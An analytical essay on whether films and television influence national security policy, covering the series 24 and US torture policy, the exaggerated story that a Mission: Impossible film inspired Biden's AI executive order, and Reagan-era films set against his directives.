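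Torture was becoming more common across television. The Parents Television Council counted 110 torture scenes in prime time from 1995 to 2001 and more than 600 from 2002 to 2005, according to the political science site Good Authority. Only about a tenth of the later scenes were in *24*. The lawyer Scott Horton, in Harper's Magazine's *How Hollywood Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the (Ticking) Bomb*, thinks the more important change was in who did the torturing. In older films it was usually the Gestapo or some other enemy, while in *24* it was the hero.

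### Six premises

The ticking-bomb scenario is an imagined case in which torturing a captive is the only way to find a bomb in time. Defenders of French torture in Algeria used it in the 1950s, and the political scientist Darius Rejali traces its popularity to a novel about that war, Jean Lartéguy's *Les Centurions* (1960). As an argument for torture it needs six premises:

1. The captive knows where the bomb is.
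2. The bomb is real.
3. It will go off very soon.
4. Torture will make him reveal the truth in time.
5. Nothing else will.
6. The government can allow torture in this case without its spreading to others.

The argument also assumes that saving enough lives can justify torture. People who think torture is always wrong reject that assumption, so they don't need to dispute the argument's factual claims. But most of the public debate has been about those claims.

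Interrogators usually can't be sure that their suspect is a bomber. If they are wrong, they will torture a man who cannot end the pain by telling the truth. Defenders of torture answer that police officers don't need certainty before they shoot a gunman, and that a good chance of saving thousands of people is enough. This is a serious reply, but anyone who makes it accepts that interrogators will torture some innocent people, a problem the ticking-bomb scenario was designed to avoid.

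Horton says the ticking-bomb scenario has never occurred in human history. He adds that a government lawyer, Steven Bradbury, described three uses of waterboarding to Congress, and that none involved anything like a ticking bomb. (In waterboarding, interrogators pour water over a prisoner's covered face so that he feels he is drowning.) In Political Violence at Glance's *Questions on Torture with Joe Young*, the researcher Joseph Young reports that the interrogators he interviewed believe the scenario never happens in practice. Nobody can know that it has never happened, but such a rare case is a poor reason for a standing interrogation programme, even if, as defenders can argue, a country should decide in advance what it would do in a rare disaster.

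The deadline also weakens the argument. *Persuasive and Unpersuasive Critiques of Torture* (Hassner 2022) argues that torture that produced information has taken weeks or months, because it works through isolation and hopelessness as well as pain. A captive who planted the bomb also knows how long he has to hold out, and one false address may delay his interrogators long enough. Defenders can reply that some people give in at once, and that with an hour left there is nothing to lose by trying.

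The most familiar dispute is whether torture produces the truth. Horton cites a prisoner named al-Libi, who said under torture that Iraq was working on weapons of mass destruction. The claim was false, but Secretary of State Colin Powell used it at the United Nations to argue for war. Defenders fairly answer that police can check an address in minutes, whereas nobody could quickly check al-Libi's claim about Iraq. Hassner accepts that torture sometimes yields accurate information, but describes the information as fragmentary and mostly useful for confirming what interrogators already suspect.

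The interrogators Young interviewed preferred to build rapport with prisoners and keep them talking. Defenders of torture object that this takes too long when a bomb is about to explode. They may be right, but if Hassner is also right, a deadline too short for building rapport is usually too short for torture as well.

The last dispute is over whether torture can be limited to emergencies. In *Testimony of Philippe Sands* (2008), the British barrister told the Senate that Britain's use of harsh techniques against the IRA in the early 1970s had probably prolonged that conflict, and that "once the door is open it is difficult to close". The Harvard law professor Alan Dershowitz had argued that officials would torture in a ticking-bomb emergency anyway, so the law should require them to get a judge's warrant first. Sands thinks this proposal undermined the people trying to stop abuse at Guantanamo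 Bay, the American prison camp in Cuba. A more modest defence of emergency torture would keep the ban and rely on prosecutors or juries to forgive an agent who had a good reason to break it.

The premises also all have to be true at once. Leaving containment aside, if each of the other five independently had an 80% chance of being true, all five would be true only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A defender of the argument might accept those odds to stop a nuclear bomb, but could no longer claim that torture was certain to save anyone.

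### What the plot supplies

A thriller writer can make almost all of these premises true through the plot. In *24* the bomb is real because the story depends on it, and an on-screen clock counts down. The audience has often watched the captive plotting, so it knows he is guilty. Danzig says that Bauer typically gets his answer within three seconds of choking a man or stabbing him in the knee. The Christian Science Monitor's *Does '24' encourage US interrogators to 'torture' detainees?* describes a scene in which Bauer shoots a suspect in one leg, threatens to shoot the other, and within ten seconds learns of a plan to assassinate the secretary of defense.

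The series also portrays torture as something that can be contained, with one brave man breaking the rules once and his institution staying uninvolved. The law professor Bell recounts a scene in which an agent resigns so that his agency will not be liable, then breaks a suspect's wrists in a car parked outside the agent's former office. The suspect gives up information that saves lives. Horton adds that characters who object to torture tend to be vain or naive, so viewers rarely hear a good case against it.

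### Citing Jack Bauer

Several public figures used the series in real arguments. At a legal conference in Canada in 2007, U.S. Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia said that Bauer had saved hundreds of thousands of lives, and asked, "Are you going to convict Jack Bauer?", as quoted in Pacific Standard's *Can Jack Bauer Convince You to Torture?*. He mentioned Bauer again in a BBC interview in February 2008, according to Harper's Magazine. Scalia's example assumes that the torture worked, which a real agent could not know beforehand, although whether a jury would convict such an agent is a reasonable legal question.

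John Yoo, who helped write the Justice Department's 2002 legal advice on interrogation, referred to *24* in his 2006 book *War by Other Means* when he asked what to do with a captured terrorist leader who knew where a nuclear weapon was. At a Republican presidential debate in May 2007, the moderator described suicide bombings at shopping centres and asked the candidates how they would question captured plotters. Rudy Giuliani and Mitt Romney supported aggressive interrogation, though both said they did not mean torture, and John McCain, who had been tortured in Vietnam, argued against it. Tom Tancredo said he would call in Jack Bauer and, by Danzig's account, got a standing ovation.

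In the season of *24* that began in January 2009, Jack Bauer testified before a Senate committee. Fox News presenters then cited his fictional testimony to defend torture, according to Media Matters' *Fox & Friends hosts, Beck cite fictional congressional testimony* (2009).

These remarks all came at least three years after the government had adopted the policy they defended, so they are evidence of how people justified torture rather than why it began. The important exception is Lieutenant Colonel Diane Beaver's account of 2002, when she was the senior military lawyer at Guantanamo. According to *The Green Light* (Sands, 2008), she led meetings that September at which 30 or more people suggested new ways to question prisoners. She recalled that they had seen the first season of *24* on cable and that Bauer "gave people lots of ideas".

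### The dates in 2002

The table sets the broadcasts beside the main decisions on interrogation.

| Date | *24* | Interrogation policy |
|---|---|---|
| November 2001 | First season begins | |
| 7 February 2002 | | President Bush decides that Guantanamo detainees cannot invoke the Geneva Conventions |
| Spring 2002 | First season ends | |
| Summer 2002 | | Pentagon officials assemble lists of harsh techniques |
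| August 2002 | | The Justice Department issues its legal advice, and the CIA waterboards a prisoner |
| Late August and September 2002 | | Beaver holds her meetings |
| 11 October 2002 | | Beaver signs an opinion that harsher techniques are lawful |
| Late October 2002 | Second season begins | |
| 2 December 2002 | | Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approves harsher techniques |

The dates are consistent with Beaver's account, because the first season had ended before her meetings began. But they rule out some versions of it, including Danzig's. He told an audience that interrogators were inspired when the second season came out on DVD, but that season, which Sands dates to October 2002, had not started when Beaver's meetings took place.

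The dates give less support to any claim that the series influenced the people who made the policy. Officials in Washington had removed the protection of the Geneva Conventions when the series had been running for only three months. Emptywheel's *senate armed services torture hearing* (2008) quotes a report by the journalist Joby Warrick that Pentagon officials were compiling interrogation techniques that summer. Notes in Emptywheel's *Senate Armed Services Torture Hearing, Three* date Beaver's first meetings to late August, after the work in Washington had begun. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2008) found that senior officials had asked how to use aggressive techniques and redefined the law to make them appear legal.

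The techniques themselves also had a more likely source than 24. A military training programme called SERE prepares soldiers to endure capture by exposing them to harsh treatment. Beaver and her commander both told Sands that SERE had provided inspiration, and several Guantanamo staff travelled to Fort Bragg for a briefing on it. The methods that Rumsfeld approved, which included making prisoners stand for hours and exploiting their fear of dogs, look much more like SERE than like Bauer's torture with a knife.

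When an interviewer for The New Republic suggested that *24* had directly influenced the techniques, Sands said more cautiously that it had contributed to a climate in which people assumed that torture works, and that the pressure to use it came from the top. Beaver did not mention television when she testified in June 2008. In *Statement*, Beaver (2008) wrote that the fear of another catastrophic attack "haunted our dreams" and that she had based her legal opinion on her own research. Her testimony doesn't contradict what she told Sands, because she was explaining the opinion and not where the techniques came from, but it does suggest that the series was a minor influence.

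Horton goes further and argues that the makers of *24* wanted to make the public more receptive to the Bush administration's torture policies. He points to contacts between Joel Surnow, the series' co-creator, and people around Vice President Dick Cheney. Surnow supported Bush, and CBS News quotes him saying that people in the administration loved the series. But Fox must have ordered it before 11 September, when there were no such policies to promote, though Horton may be right about later seasons.

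The officials who wrote the policy had just seen nearly 3,000 people die, and they feared another attack. *24* was neither necessary to their decision nor its trigger. At most, it reinforced what some of them already thought, and there is no record from 2002 of any of them watching it.

### General Finnegan's visit

The evidence about soldiers is stronger. In November 2006, Brigadier General Patrick Finnegan, the dean of the US Military Academy at West Point, and three experienced military and FBI interrogators met the makers of *24* in California. Human Rights First had arranged the visit. According to Danzig, who was there, the meeting was planned for one hour but lasted four, and the producers had never spoken to an interrogator in six seasons of the show.

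Finnegan told them the series was harming the training and conduct of real soldiers, and suggested an episode in which torture backfires. The Christian Science Monitor also quotes Gary Solis, who had designed West Point's course on the law of war. His students often brought up Bauer in class, and many shared Bauer's motto, "Whatever it takes". Solis told them that in real life Bauer would be prosecuted, but said persuading them was "like trying to stomp out an anthill".

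Some accounts go beyond cadets' classroom arguments for torture and describe soldiers copying what they saw on screen. Tony Lagouranis, a former army interrogator in Iraq who also attended the meeting, said that people watched such shows and then did "the same things they've just seen" to prisoners. He later told the researchers Erin Kearns and Joseph Young that he and his colleagues had received tapes of *24* in Iraq and had taken ideas from it despite their training, according to the University of Alabama (2020). Danzig cites notes from an army inspector general's inquiry, in which a platoon leader reported that sergeants questioning new captives used techniques they remembered from films and television. The notes do not single out *24*, but they are more useful than an interview arranged by campaigners because the army recorded them for its own purposes.

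The conservative blogger Rick Moran called the idea that soldiers imitated television absurd. He blamed the abuse of prisoners, which by then had led to more than 700 army investigations, on poor discipline and leadership or on the decision to deny prisoners the protection of the Geneva Conventions. He may well be right about the main causes, but soldiers could still have imitated what they watched. Those who no longer knew what the rules were had to get their ideas from somewhere. Imitation was probably more likely in Iraq than at Guantanamo, where Beaver says interrogators could not improvise without their commanders' approval. Nobody has counted how many soldiers copied something from television, and the testimony comes from a few people.

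The visit had some effect. Young says the producers tried to moderate the series a little. One of them, Howard Gordon, appeared in a training film for Human Rights First, but Surnow refused to take part and continued to say that torture works. By Danzig's count, 1,200 military educators used the group's films, which contrast Bauer's methods with real interrogation.

### Kearns and Young's experiment

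*If Torture is Wrong, What About 24?* (Kearns and Young, 2017) describes an experiment on whether watching *24* changes people's opinions on torture. Kearns and Young randomly assigned 150 students to three groups. The first group watched a clip from the series in which torture produced information that stopped an attack, the second watched a clip in which torture failed, and the third watched an interrogation without torture. The students also answered questions and watched videos about marijuana and an oil pipeline so that they would not guess the study's purpose. They stated their views on torture before and after the clips, and could then sign a petition to Congress for or against it.

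Students who had seen torture succeed became more supportive of it, while those who had seen it fail did not change their minds. Both groups were more likely than the control group to sign a petition. Pacific Standard reports that they became more likely to sign in favour of torture, but the study's abstract refers only to "a petition on torture", and the researchers' own article in Good Authority says that those who saw it fail signed in line with their existing beliefs. The clips therefore seem to have made students more willing to act on their opinion about torture, whichever side they were on.

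The published summaries give the direction of these effects but not their size. With about 50 students in each group, the study could reliably detect only fairly large differences between groups, of a little over half a standard deviation or more. It measured opinions straight after a short clip, so it cannot show whether the change lasted a week or how watching the series for eight years would affect someone's opinions.

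The finding about failure is also uncertain. According to Pacific Standard, the researchers made the "ineffective" clip by cutting it off before the result. If so, students did not see torture fail, and they may have assumed it worked, as it nearly always does in the series.

Kearns and Young ran more experiments for their book, *Tortured Logic*, and again found that seeing torture succeed raised support for it, while seeing it fail did not lower support. A clip of a fist fight reduced support for torture, which suggests that violence in general did not cause the increase. Young also reports that Americans were more willing to approve of torturing a Middle Eastern captive than an American, British or Chinese one.

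A later study limits how far these results apply. Kearns and Delehanty (2021), in *The Fast & The Furious...Torturous?*, showed American adults scenes from popular films with four different age ratings. Viewers recognised the torture as torture, but watching it did not change their support for the practice. Most of these films were not about terrorism. Torture scenes seem to persuade people when the plot also includes a threat like a ticking bomb.

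### Did the public change its mind?

American support for torture rose during the decade *24* was on the air. *‘Everybody Breaks Eventually’*, a thesis on the series, finds that 60 percent of Americans opposed torture as a way to get information just after the 2001 attacks, but that a majority supported it from 2009. A 2012 poll by the political scientist Amy Zegart found support 14 percentage points higher than in a 2005 poll that asked the same questions, according to Common Dreams' *Winning Message If You Love Waterboarding Vote Romney* (2012). The share who approved of chaining prisoners naked in cold rooms rose from 18 to 30 percent.

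The series is an unlikely reason for the change in public opinion on torture, because it had already been popular for years when opinion changed. Torture scenes became common on television from 2002, but for most of the decade opponents of torture still outnumbered supporters. The balance changed at about the time President Barack Obama took office and banned the practice. A Pew poll cited by Common Dreams (2009) found that Republican support had stayed fairly steady at 67 percent, while Democratic support had risen to a record 47 percent. Other researchers, cited by Hassner, attribute the change around 2008 mainly to Republicans.

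The political scientist Jonathan Ladd suggests instead that people take their opinions on torture from politicians they already trust. If so, Cheney's public defence of the programme would have mattered more than Bauer. The thesis says that it cannot establish a causal link between the series and public opinion. The experiments make it plausible that the series had some influence, but the polls cannot show how much.

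Factual evidence has done little to reverse the trend. Kearns and Young were in the middle of their research in 2014 when the Senate published a report finding that CIA torture had produced little useful intelligence. They expected the report to change people's views, but the results were inconclusive.

Hassner found that relaxing the deadline lowered support for torture more than casting doubt on what the suspect would reveal. In April 2021 he asked 1,031 American adults to imagine that the CIA held a suspect who knew about a coming attack. Nearly 76 percent of those who read only that scenario approved of depriving him of sleep, as did 74 percent of those told that he would probably reveal nothing new. In another group, told that the interrogation might last a month, support fell to 60 percent. It fell because a month of sleep deprivation seemed cruel, not because people thought it wouldn't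 work.

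## Why accounts of influence grow and failures are forgotten

Most claims that a story changed policy start from a real event. Reagan watched *WarGames*, and *The Day After* depressed him. But people exaggerate the effect on policy when they retell these incidents, and they forget the films and novels that had no effect. These are separate errors, so correcting one does not correct the other.

Forgetting the failures produces survivorship bias. Suppose authors write a hundred alarming thrillers about national security, and two of them reach a president who then acts. Someone who has heard only of those two will think such thrillers usually influence policy, and will be wrong even if both accounts are accurate. Correcting that impression requires finding the other 98 thrillers.

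As people repeat a true anecdote, they make its causal claim stronger, so a story that a president mentioned a film becomes one in which he acted on it. Detecting this requires finding the earliest version and seeing what later writers added. A list of failures doesn't help, because the exaggeration happens within a single case.

Exaggeration also makes survivorship bias worse, since people are more likely to remember the exaggerated version. Open Culture (2015) repeats a statement that Reagan "urged Congress" to take computer security seriously after seeing *WarGames*. In Kaplan's account, Reagan told some members of Congress the plot but didn't urge them to do anything.

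### Who prefers the stronger version

Filmmakers benefit most obviously from stories about a film's influence. Nicholas Meyer's claims for *The Day After* grew over 40 years until he was saying it had helped end the Cold War. Advocates gain a precedent to show donors when they want money for their own film. Officials can use a film to make a president seem attentive and human on a dull subject, with no political downside. Journalists know that people who would skip an article about reporting requirements for software companies may well read one about Tom Cruise.

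Some people, such as former officials, have an interest in playing down a film's influence, and their denials need the same scrutiny as a director's boasts. But hardly anyone gains by establishing that a particular film had no effect, which is one reason so few people have tried.

### Bruce Reed's remark

In a case from 2023, the exaggeration happened within days. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order on artificial intelligence that required leading developers to share safety test results with the government. It also directed agencies to write standards for testing AI systems and guidance on labelling AI-generated content. That morning an Associated Press article, *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), described how Biden had come to care about the subject. His Cabinet had discussed AI at two meetings, and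 so had his science advisers. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software clone a voice from three seconds of speech.

Two short paragraphs of the news story are about a film. Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David with Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff. In the film, Tom Cruise's character fights a rogue AI that sinks a submarine. Reed told the reporters that if Biden had not already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". That wording normally implies that Biden was concerned before he saw the film, so Reed was claiming at most that it added to his concern.

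The political scientist Drezner, in *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, collected six of the headlines that followed. Deadline and IGN said Biden grew more worried after the film, which is a fair summary of Reed's joke. *Entertainment Weekly* said he signed the order "after watching" it, which was accurate about the timing but could lead readers to assume the film was the cause. *The Times* of London said the film stoked his fears, and *People* said he felt more pressure to create safeguards. The AV Club wrote that he "apparently started taking AI seriously" after the film, which contradicts Reed. Drezner found that none of the six articles added any information about the order to what the Associated Press had reported. He teaches a course covering how popular culture can inform policy, so he had no professional reason to play down the film's influence.

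*Fortune* carried the Associated Press article on 30 October. Two days later it ran its own, *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden’s new order*, in which Hagy and Jones (2023) wrote that the film "helped inspire" the order. Further down, they acknowledged that nobody had said when Biden watched the film, that the order had been months in the making, and that he had been alarmed about AI before he saw it.

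Later writers altered even these qualifications. In Popverse's *Tom Cruise's Mission*, Reed explains that the decision took months and that Biden was alarmed "long before" he saw the film. That is probably true, but neither statement appears in the quotations from Reed that the Associated Press printed. The headline of Best Life's *Joe Biden Issued Executive Order After "Mission* adds that the film "Scared Him" and attributes this to the White House, though no one there had said it on the record. The columnist Millard wrote that the film had reportedly left Biden "shaken" and that this might be the only executive order "ever inspired by Tom Cruise".

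These articles mostly kept the qualifications in their text, so a careful reader of any one of them could tell that the film mattered little. But many more people see a headline than read the article, and the next writer may also start from the headline. Drezner calls the result a "stylized fact", a simplified claim that everyone repeats and that isn't entirely false.

### When work on the order began

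The dates show how little the film can have contributed. Diamond had reported on the White House's AI work for CNN in June, in *From ChatGPT to executive orders*. Boak (2023) covered Biden's meeting with AI experts that month in *Biden is calling in all the AI bigwigs to debate the future*, and wrote that top officials were meeting on the subject two or three times a week. In July, a White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, described the order as in progress.

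| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early April | An aide demonstrates ChatGPT to Biden, who tells his advisers that AI should be a top priority |
| Spring | Senior officials begin meeting on AI two or three times a week |
| 20 June | Biden meets AI experts in San Francisco; officials are already preparing executive orders |
| 12 July | The film opens |
| 21 July | The White House says it is developing an executive order on AI |
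| Unknown | Biden watches the film at Camp David |
| 26 October | Biden and his aides spend 70 minutes finalising the order |
| 30 October | Biden signs it |

Reagan saw *The Day After* almost six weeks before the public did. If Biden had seen *Dead Reckoning* equally early, he would have watched it at the start of June, when his officials had already been meeting on AI for weeks. According to the Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months to shape the White House’s*, Biden also asked former president Barack Obama that June to help with the order. The film therefore didn't start the work on the order and wasn't necessary for it. It could still have affected a detail during the drafting, but no one has named one. Boak and O'Brien do link a provision to fake images and voices Biden had seen and heard, which they report led him to prioritize labelling AI-generated material.

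If something on a screen did hasten the order, it was more likely the chatbot than the film. In April, according to Diamond, the aide asked ChatGPT to turn a Supreme Court ruling about New Jersey and Delaware into a Bruce Springsteen song, and it began writing the lyrics at once. Biden was impressed, and by the end of the meeting he was reminding his advisers about their priorities, though they had already known them for weeks.

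### How many matches would chance produce?

Returning to Reed's own words corrects the exaggeration. Correcting for survivorship bias requires a count of all the stories that could have changed policy, including those that nobody now mentions. This count is easiest for Reagan among presidents, because lists of both his films and his directives survive.

The Reagan Library lists 363 screenings at Camp David and the White House. On a fairly strict count, 35 were mainly about war, spies or weapons, including *Das Boot*, *Red Dawn*, *Top Gun* and five James Bond films. A looser count that includes army comedies, Civil War westerns and battles in space comes to nearly 60. The true number is higher. Widescreenings' *When the Reagans screened ‘Reds’ at the White House with Warren Beatty* points out that the list omits *The Day After*, and no list covers everything Reagan read or saw on television.

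The Reagan Library's *National Security Decision Directives (NSDDs)* lists directives numbered up to 325, or about 3.4 a month over eight years. With so many films and directives, coincidences between them are easy to find.

- On 4 January 1985 Reagan watched *The Killing Fields*, about the Cambodian genocide. One of his next few directives was NSDD 158, on "the Kampuchea problem", Kampuchea being the country's name at the time.
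- On 1 March 1986 he watched *Iron Eagle*, in which a teenager flies a fighter jet to rescue his father from a hostile Arab state. About six weeks later he signed NSDD 224, on operations against Libya, and American aircraft bombed the country.
- On 17 November 1983, five months after he watched *WarGames*, he signed NSDD 113, on the security of communications systems that key officials used. The directive that Kaplan credits to the film took 15 months.

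Reagan had signed a directive against Libyan support for terrorism six weeks before he saw *Iron Eagle*, and a bomb killed American soldiers in a Berlin nightclub that April, so the dates are no reason to believe that the film influenced his policy on Libya. Vietnam's occupation of Cambodia had also been a diplomatic problem since 1979. Still, a good quotation from an aide would turn either coincidence into a convincing anecdote.

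A rough calculation shows how many such matches to expect if no film had any influence at all. It depends on these assumptions:

- Reagan saw 35 relevant films and signed 325 directives at a steady rate over 96 months.
- A directive matches a film if someone who knew the plot could plausibly credit the film with it.
- Every directive has the same chance, *p*, of matching any given film, and the matches are independent of one another.

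The expected number of films with at least one match is then 35 × (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ), where *k* is the number of directives Reagan signed in the period after each screening. He signed about 10 in three months and about 51 in 15 months, which is roughly the gap between *WarGames* and NSDD-145.

| Chance that a directive matches a film | Films matched within 3 months | Films matched within 15 months |
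|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 6.5 | 22.5 |
| 1 in 200 | 1.7 | 7.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4 | 1.7 |

Nobody knows the right value of *p*. Of the 50 or so directives that followed *The Killing Fields* within 15 months, one was about Cambodia, so 1 in 50 is possible for some films. It is too high for most, since many directives would be hard to connect with a given film, as a directive on Micronesia would be with *Das Boot*. At 1 in 200, about eight of the 35 films would look influential by chance alone. Even at 1 in 1,000, one or two would.

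The assumptions are crude. The contents list of a collection edited by Simpson (1995) implies 17 directives in 1981 and 55 in 1982, so the rate was far from steady. The assumption of independence probably matters more, because film producers and security officials follow the same news. A year of hijackings tends to produce both thrillers about terrorists and directives about them, which makes coincidences more common than the table suggests. But *WarGames* and NSDD-145 share an unusually specific subject for 1983, so a low value of *p* is more reasonable for them than for a Bond film.

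### Films that governments watched and ignored

Some stories reached large audiences and drew officials' attention but left policy much as it was. In *On the Beach* (1959), fallout from a nuclear war drifts towards the last survivors, in Australia. President Dwight Eisenhower's cabinet discussed the film shortly before its premiere, and officials prepared answers to the questions they expected, but nobody has traced a change in nuclear policy to the film.

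The British government paid even closer attention to *The War Game* (1965), Peter Watkins's film for the BBC about a nuclear attack on Kent. The BBC showed it to senior officials, decided it was too horrifying to broadcast, and kept it off television until 1985, though it played in cinemas and won an Academy Award. In 1968 the government disbanded the Civil Defence Corps, whose preparations Watkins had made look useless. Ministers were cutting spending of all kinds after devaluing the pound, but an admirer of the film could easily credit it with the decision.

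*Contagion* (2011), a thriller about a pandemic, is a less clear-cut failure. Leading epidemiologists advised on the film, yet governments let their stocks of masks run down over the following decade. In 2021 the British health secretary, Matt Hancock, said the film had influenced his thinking about vaccines. If so, it helped him after the pandemic had begun.

The best recent example is Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025), which Netflix began streaming that October. In the film, a single nuclear missile from an unknown enemy heads for Chicago. The army fires two interceptors, but one malfunctions and the other misses, and the characters have minutes left to decide what to do.

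The Pentagon had responded before then. On 16 October its Missile Defense Agency circulated an internal memo, which Bloomberg obtained. The agency did not want its leaders to be "surprised" if the film came up in meetings, according to Bloomberg's report in The Japan Times (2025). It argued that its interceptors had a perfect record in recent tests. Task & Purpose's *Pentagon reportedly upset over Netflix’s nuclear war movie ‘A House of Dynamite’* reports that the agency also argued that the film "reinforces" the need for missile defence because it shows that deterrence can fail. Reagan's staff had taken the same approach to *The Day After*.

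Critics of missile defence, like its supporters, used the film to repeat what they already believed. Senator Markey (2025) wrote to the defense secretary on 30 October that the film was accurate and that the department was misrepresenting its tests. He cited an American Physical Society count in which interceptors had hit their targets in 55 percent of 20 tests since 1999. The two sides' figures are compatible, because a run of recent successes can follow many early failures. The physicist Grego (2025) also sided with the film in *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right*, though she called the full answer more nuanced.

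RAND's *'House of Dynamite' and Where U.S. Missile Defense Goes from Here* (2025) suggests that the film could have political impact, as *Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail Safe* did in the 1960s. The paper, written by two specialists in nuclear policy, does not name a policy that either of those films changed, so the hope for the new film rests on an undemonstrated precedent.

President Donald Trump ordered a national missile shield, later called Golden Dome, in January 2025, nine months before Bigelow's film came out. In November 2026 Senate appropriators cut his $17 billion request for it in a draft bill (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The Republican-led committee complained that the programme depended too heavily on reconciliation, a special procedure for passing budget measures. A year is a short time to judge a film's influence. Congress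 may yet pay for a much larger shield, and if it does, someone will probably credit the film.

### What coincidence cannot explain

*WarGames* could still have changed policy even if most films change nothing, just as one drug can work even though most new drugs fail in trials. The calculation above shows only that a related directive following a film is weak evidence of the film's influence. For the best cases, there is also evidence from the questions that Reagan and Clinton reportedly asked their officials.

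A hypothetical example shows how much stronger the evidence becomes if Reagan also questioned his officials about a film's plot. Suppose that exactly one of his 35 films hastened a directive, and that *p* is 1 in 200. Between seven and eight of the other 34 would also match a directive within 15 months by chance, so a film with a match would have about a 12 percent chance of being the influential one. Now suppose that the influential film made Reagan question his officials about the plot, and that he did the same after one in 20 of the films that influenced nothing. A film with both a match and a question would have about a 72 percent chance of being the influential one.

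That figure depends heavily on how often presidents ask such questions idly. If Reagan asked about one in eight of the films that led nowhere, the chance falls to about half. The story about Reagan and *WarGames* also apparently first reached print when NSDD-145 was already well known and the question was worth remembering. Questions that lead to nothing rarely get into memoirs, so questions lead to policies more often in the surviving anecdotes than they did in reality. Historians could estimate the true rate for Reagan by searching the notes of his meetings for mentions of the other 34 films.

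## Conditions under which a story moves security policy

A president can ask about a film, forget the answer, and leave policy unchanged. When Reagan asked about *WarGames*, a general passed the question to an official who already had firm views on the subject, and nobody with the power to block the resulting directive fought it until after Reagan had signed it. Comparing the cases suggests six conditions that make a story more likely to change policy. Each needs a fairly strict definition, because the conditions are only useful if a case can fail them.

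1. A decision-maker meets the story. Someone who can approve the policy, or who reports directly to that person, watches, reads or plays it before the decision. A large public audience is not enough.
2. Trusted insiders confirm its central danger. Advisers on whom the decision-maker already relies say that the main threat is real. The condition fails if they dismiss it or if nobody asks them.
3. A ready policy exists. Specialists have worked out a proposal before the story draws attention to the problem. It fails if officials must start by finding out what could be done.
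4. The remedy is specific and within the government's power. An order, a contract or a law would be enough. It fails if the remedy needs a foreign government's consent or a technology that nobody has invented.
5. A real event points the same way. In the three years or so before the decision, something happens that an ordinary newspaper reader would recognise as the same kind of danger.
6. Organised opposition is weak or late. No group able to block the policy, such as a majority in Congress or a powerful department, fights it before the government adopts it.

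The condition that a policy be ready comes from Kingdon's theory of policy windows. He also wrote about crises and disasters that focus attention on a problem, organised political forces, and the technical feasibility of proposals, so the last three conditions draw heavily on his work too. Among the cases, Reagan's and Clinton's questions suggested the first two conditions, and Congress's delayed revolt against the National Security Agency suggested that opposition might come too late to matter. The strict version of the fourth condition comes from the fact that one department could buy smallpox vaccine but not spare hospital beds.

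Only the first condition is entirely about the story. The last four would help almost any policy, with or without a film about it.

### Kirby's "WarGames effect"

David Kirby, the former geneticist who named this effect, has the best-known theory of how experts use fiction to win support. He took the idea from the film theorist Joel Black, who had cited *WarGames* as a case of filmmakers scaring people into action. Kirby interviewed scientific advisers and found that many wanted to frighten the public into supporting a cause financially, politically or scientifically. He told MEL Magazine that their films work like the Ghost of Christmas Future in *A Christmas Carol*, who shows Scrooge a terrible future while he can still prevent it. His example in Walker Art Center's *Too Much Truth* is *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), a film about sudden climate change.

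In this theory, it matters whether people think the threat can be prevented. *The Day After* frightened people, but in one survey, viewers were less confident after watching it that their political actions could help prevent a nuclear war. A frightened official also needs something to do, so the fourth condition requires a specific remedy.

Kirby's asteroid example shows both the appeal of the theory and its main weakness. *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* (both 1998) may have hastened NASA's promise that year to find 90 percent of the largest nearby asteroids within a decade, but they did not put asteroids on the agenda. Scientists who advised on the films hoped to reduce what Kirby calls the "giggle factor", people's tendency to laugh at the idea of an asteroid hitting the Earth. He says the films brought about public hearings, and the House of Representatives did hold one that May, two weeks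 after *Deep Impact* opened. But astronomers had proposed a search in 1992, a House committee had held a hearing on the subject in 1993, and the world had watched pieces of a comet crash into Jupiter in 1994.

Interviews with advisers are good evidence of what they hoped to achieve but much weaker evidence that they achieved it, since advisers who gave up their time to change policy would like to think they succeeded. Kirby has continued to argue for the value of such films. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) summarises his recent essay on *Gattaca* (1997), a film set in a society that judges people by their genes from birth, as showing that films can sometimes convey worries about a technology better than academic treatises. That claim may well be true, but it is about public understanding, not legislation.

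### Technologies that work on screen

*The Future Is Now* (Kirby, 2010) introduced a second idea, the "diegetic prototype", which is an invention that works within the world of a story. Near Future Laboratory's *Lab Coats In Hollywood* quotes Kirby's explanation that such depictions show audiences a technology's "need, viability and benevolence". Characters use the device as an ordinary object, and it breaks down only if the plot requires it to.

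This is nearly the opposite of the WarGames effect, because the story promotes a remedy instead of showing a danger. It could also mislead officials about the third condition, that a policy is ready. Clancy's weapons work almost perfectly, so a reader could easily conclude that a project still in development was ready to buy. Evidence of readiness therefore has to come from outside the story, from drafts, budgets or test results.

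*Precog visions*, a study of the film *Minority Report* (2002), complicates Kirby's account. In the film, police arrest people for murders that psychics have foreseen. The study traces how the technology press covered three technologies associated with the film: gesture-controlled computers, targeted advertising and predictive policing. It finds that some worked as diegetic prototypes, but that journalists interpreted, misinterpreted and remixed what the film had shown. Real predictive policing relies on crime data rather than psychics, and the police in the film eventually abandon their system. People may therefore remember the technology in a film intended as a warning but forget the problems it showed.

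### Absorption in a story

Psychologists have tested whether fiction changes beliefs, which is easier to study than whether it changes policy. Much of their work builds on *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000). Green and Brock use "transportation" to mean absorption in a story, when attention, feelings and mental images are all focused on its events. They argue that absorbed readers are less likely to dispute what the story implies.

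In their first experiment, 97 students read a nine-page account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Some saw it laid out as a newspaper report and others as a magazine short story. The students then answered questions about their beliefs and how absorbed they had been. The more absorbed half averaged 96 out of 120 for wanting to restrict psychiatric patients' freedom, compared with 87 for the less absorbed half, a difference just short of statistical significance. Calling the story fact or fiction made almost no difference to their answers. Reagan could likewise know that *WarGames* was fiction and still worry about it.

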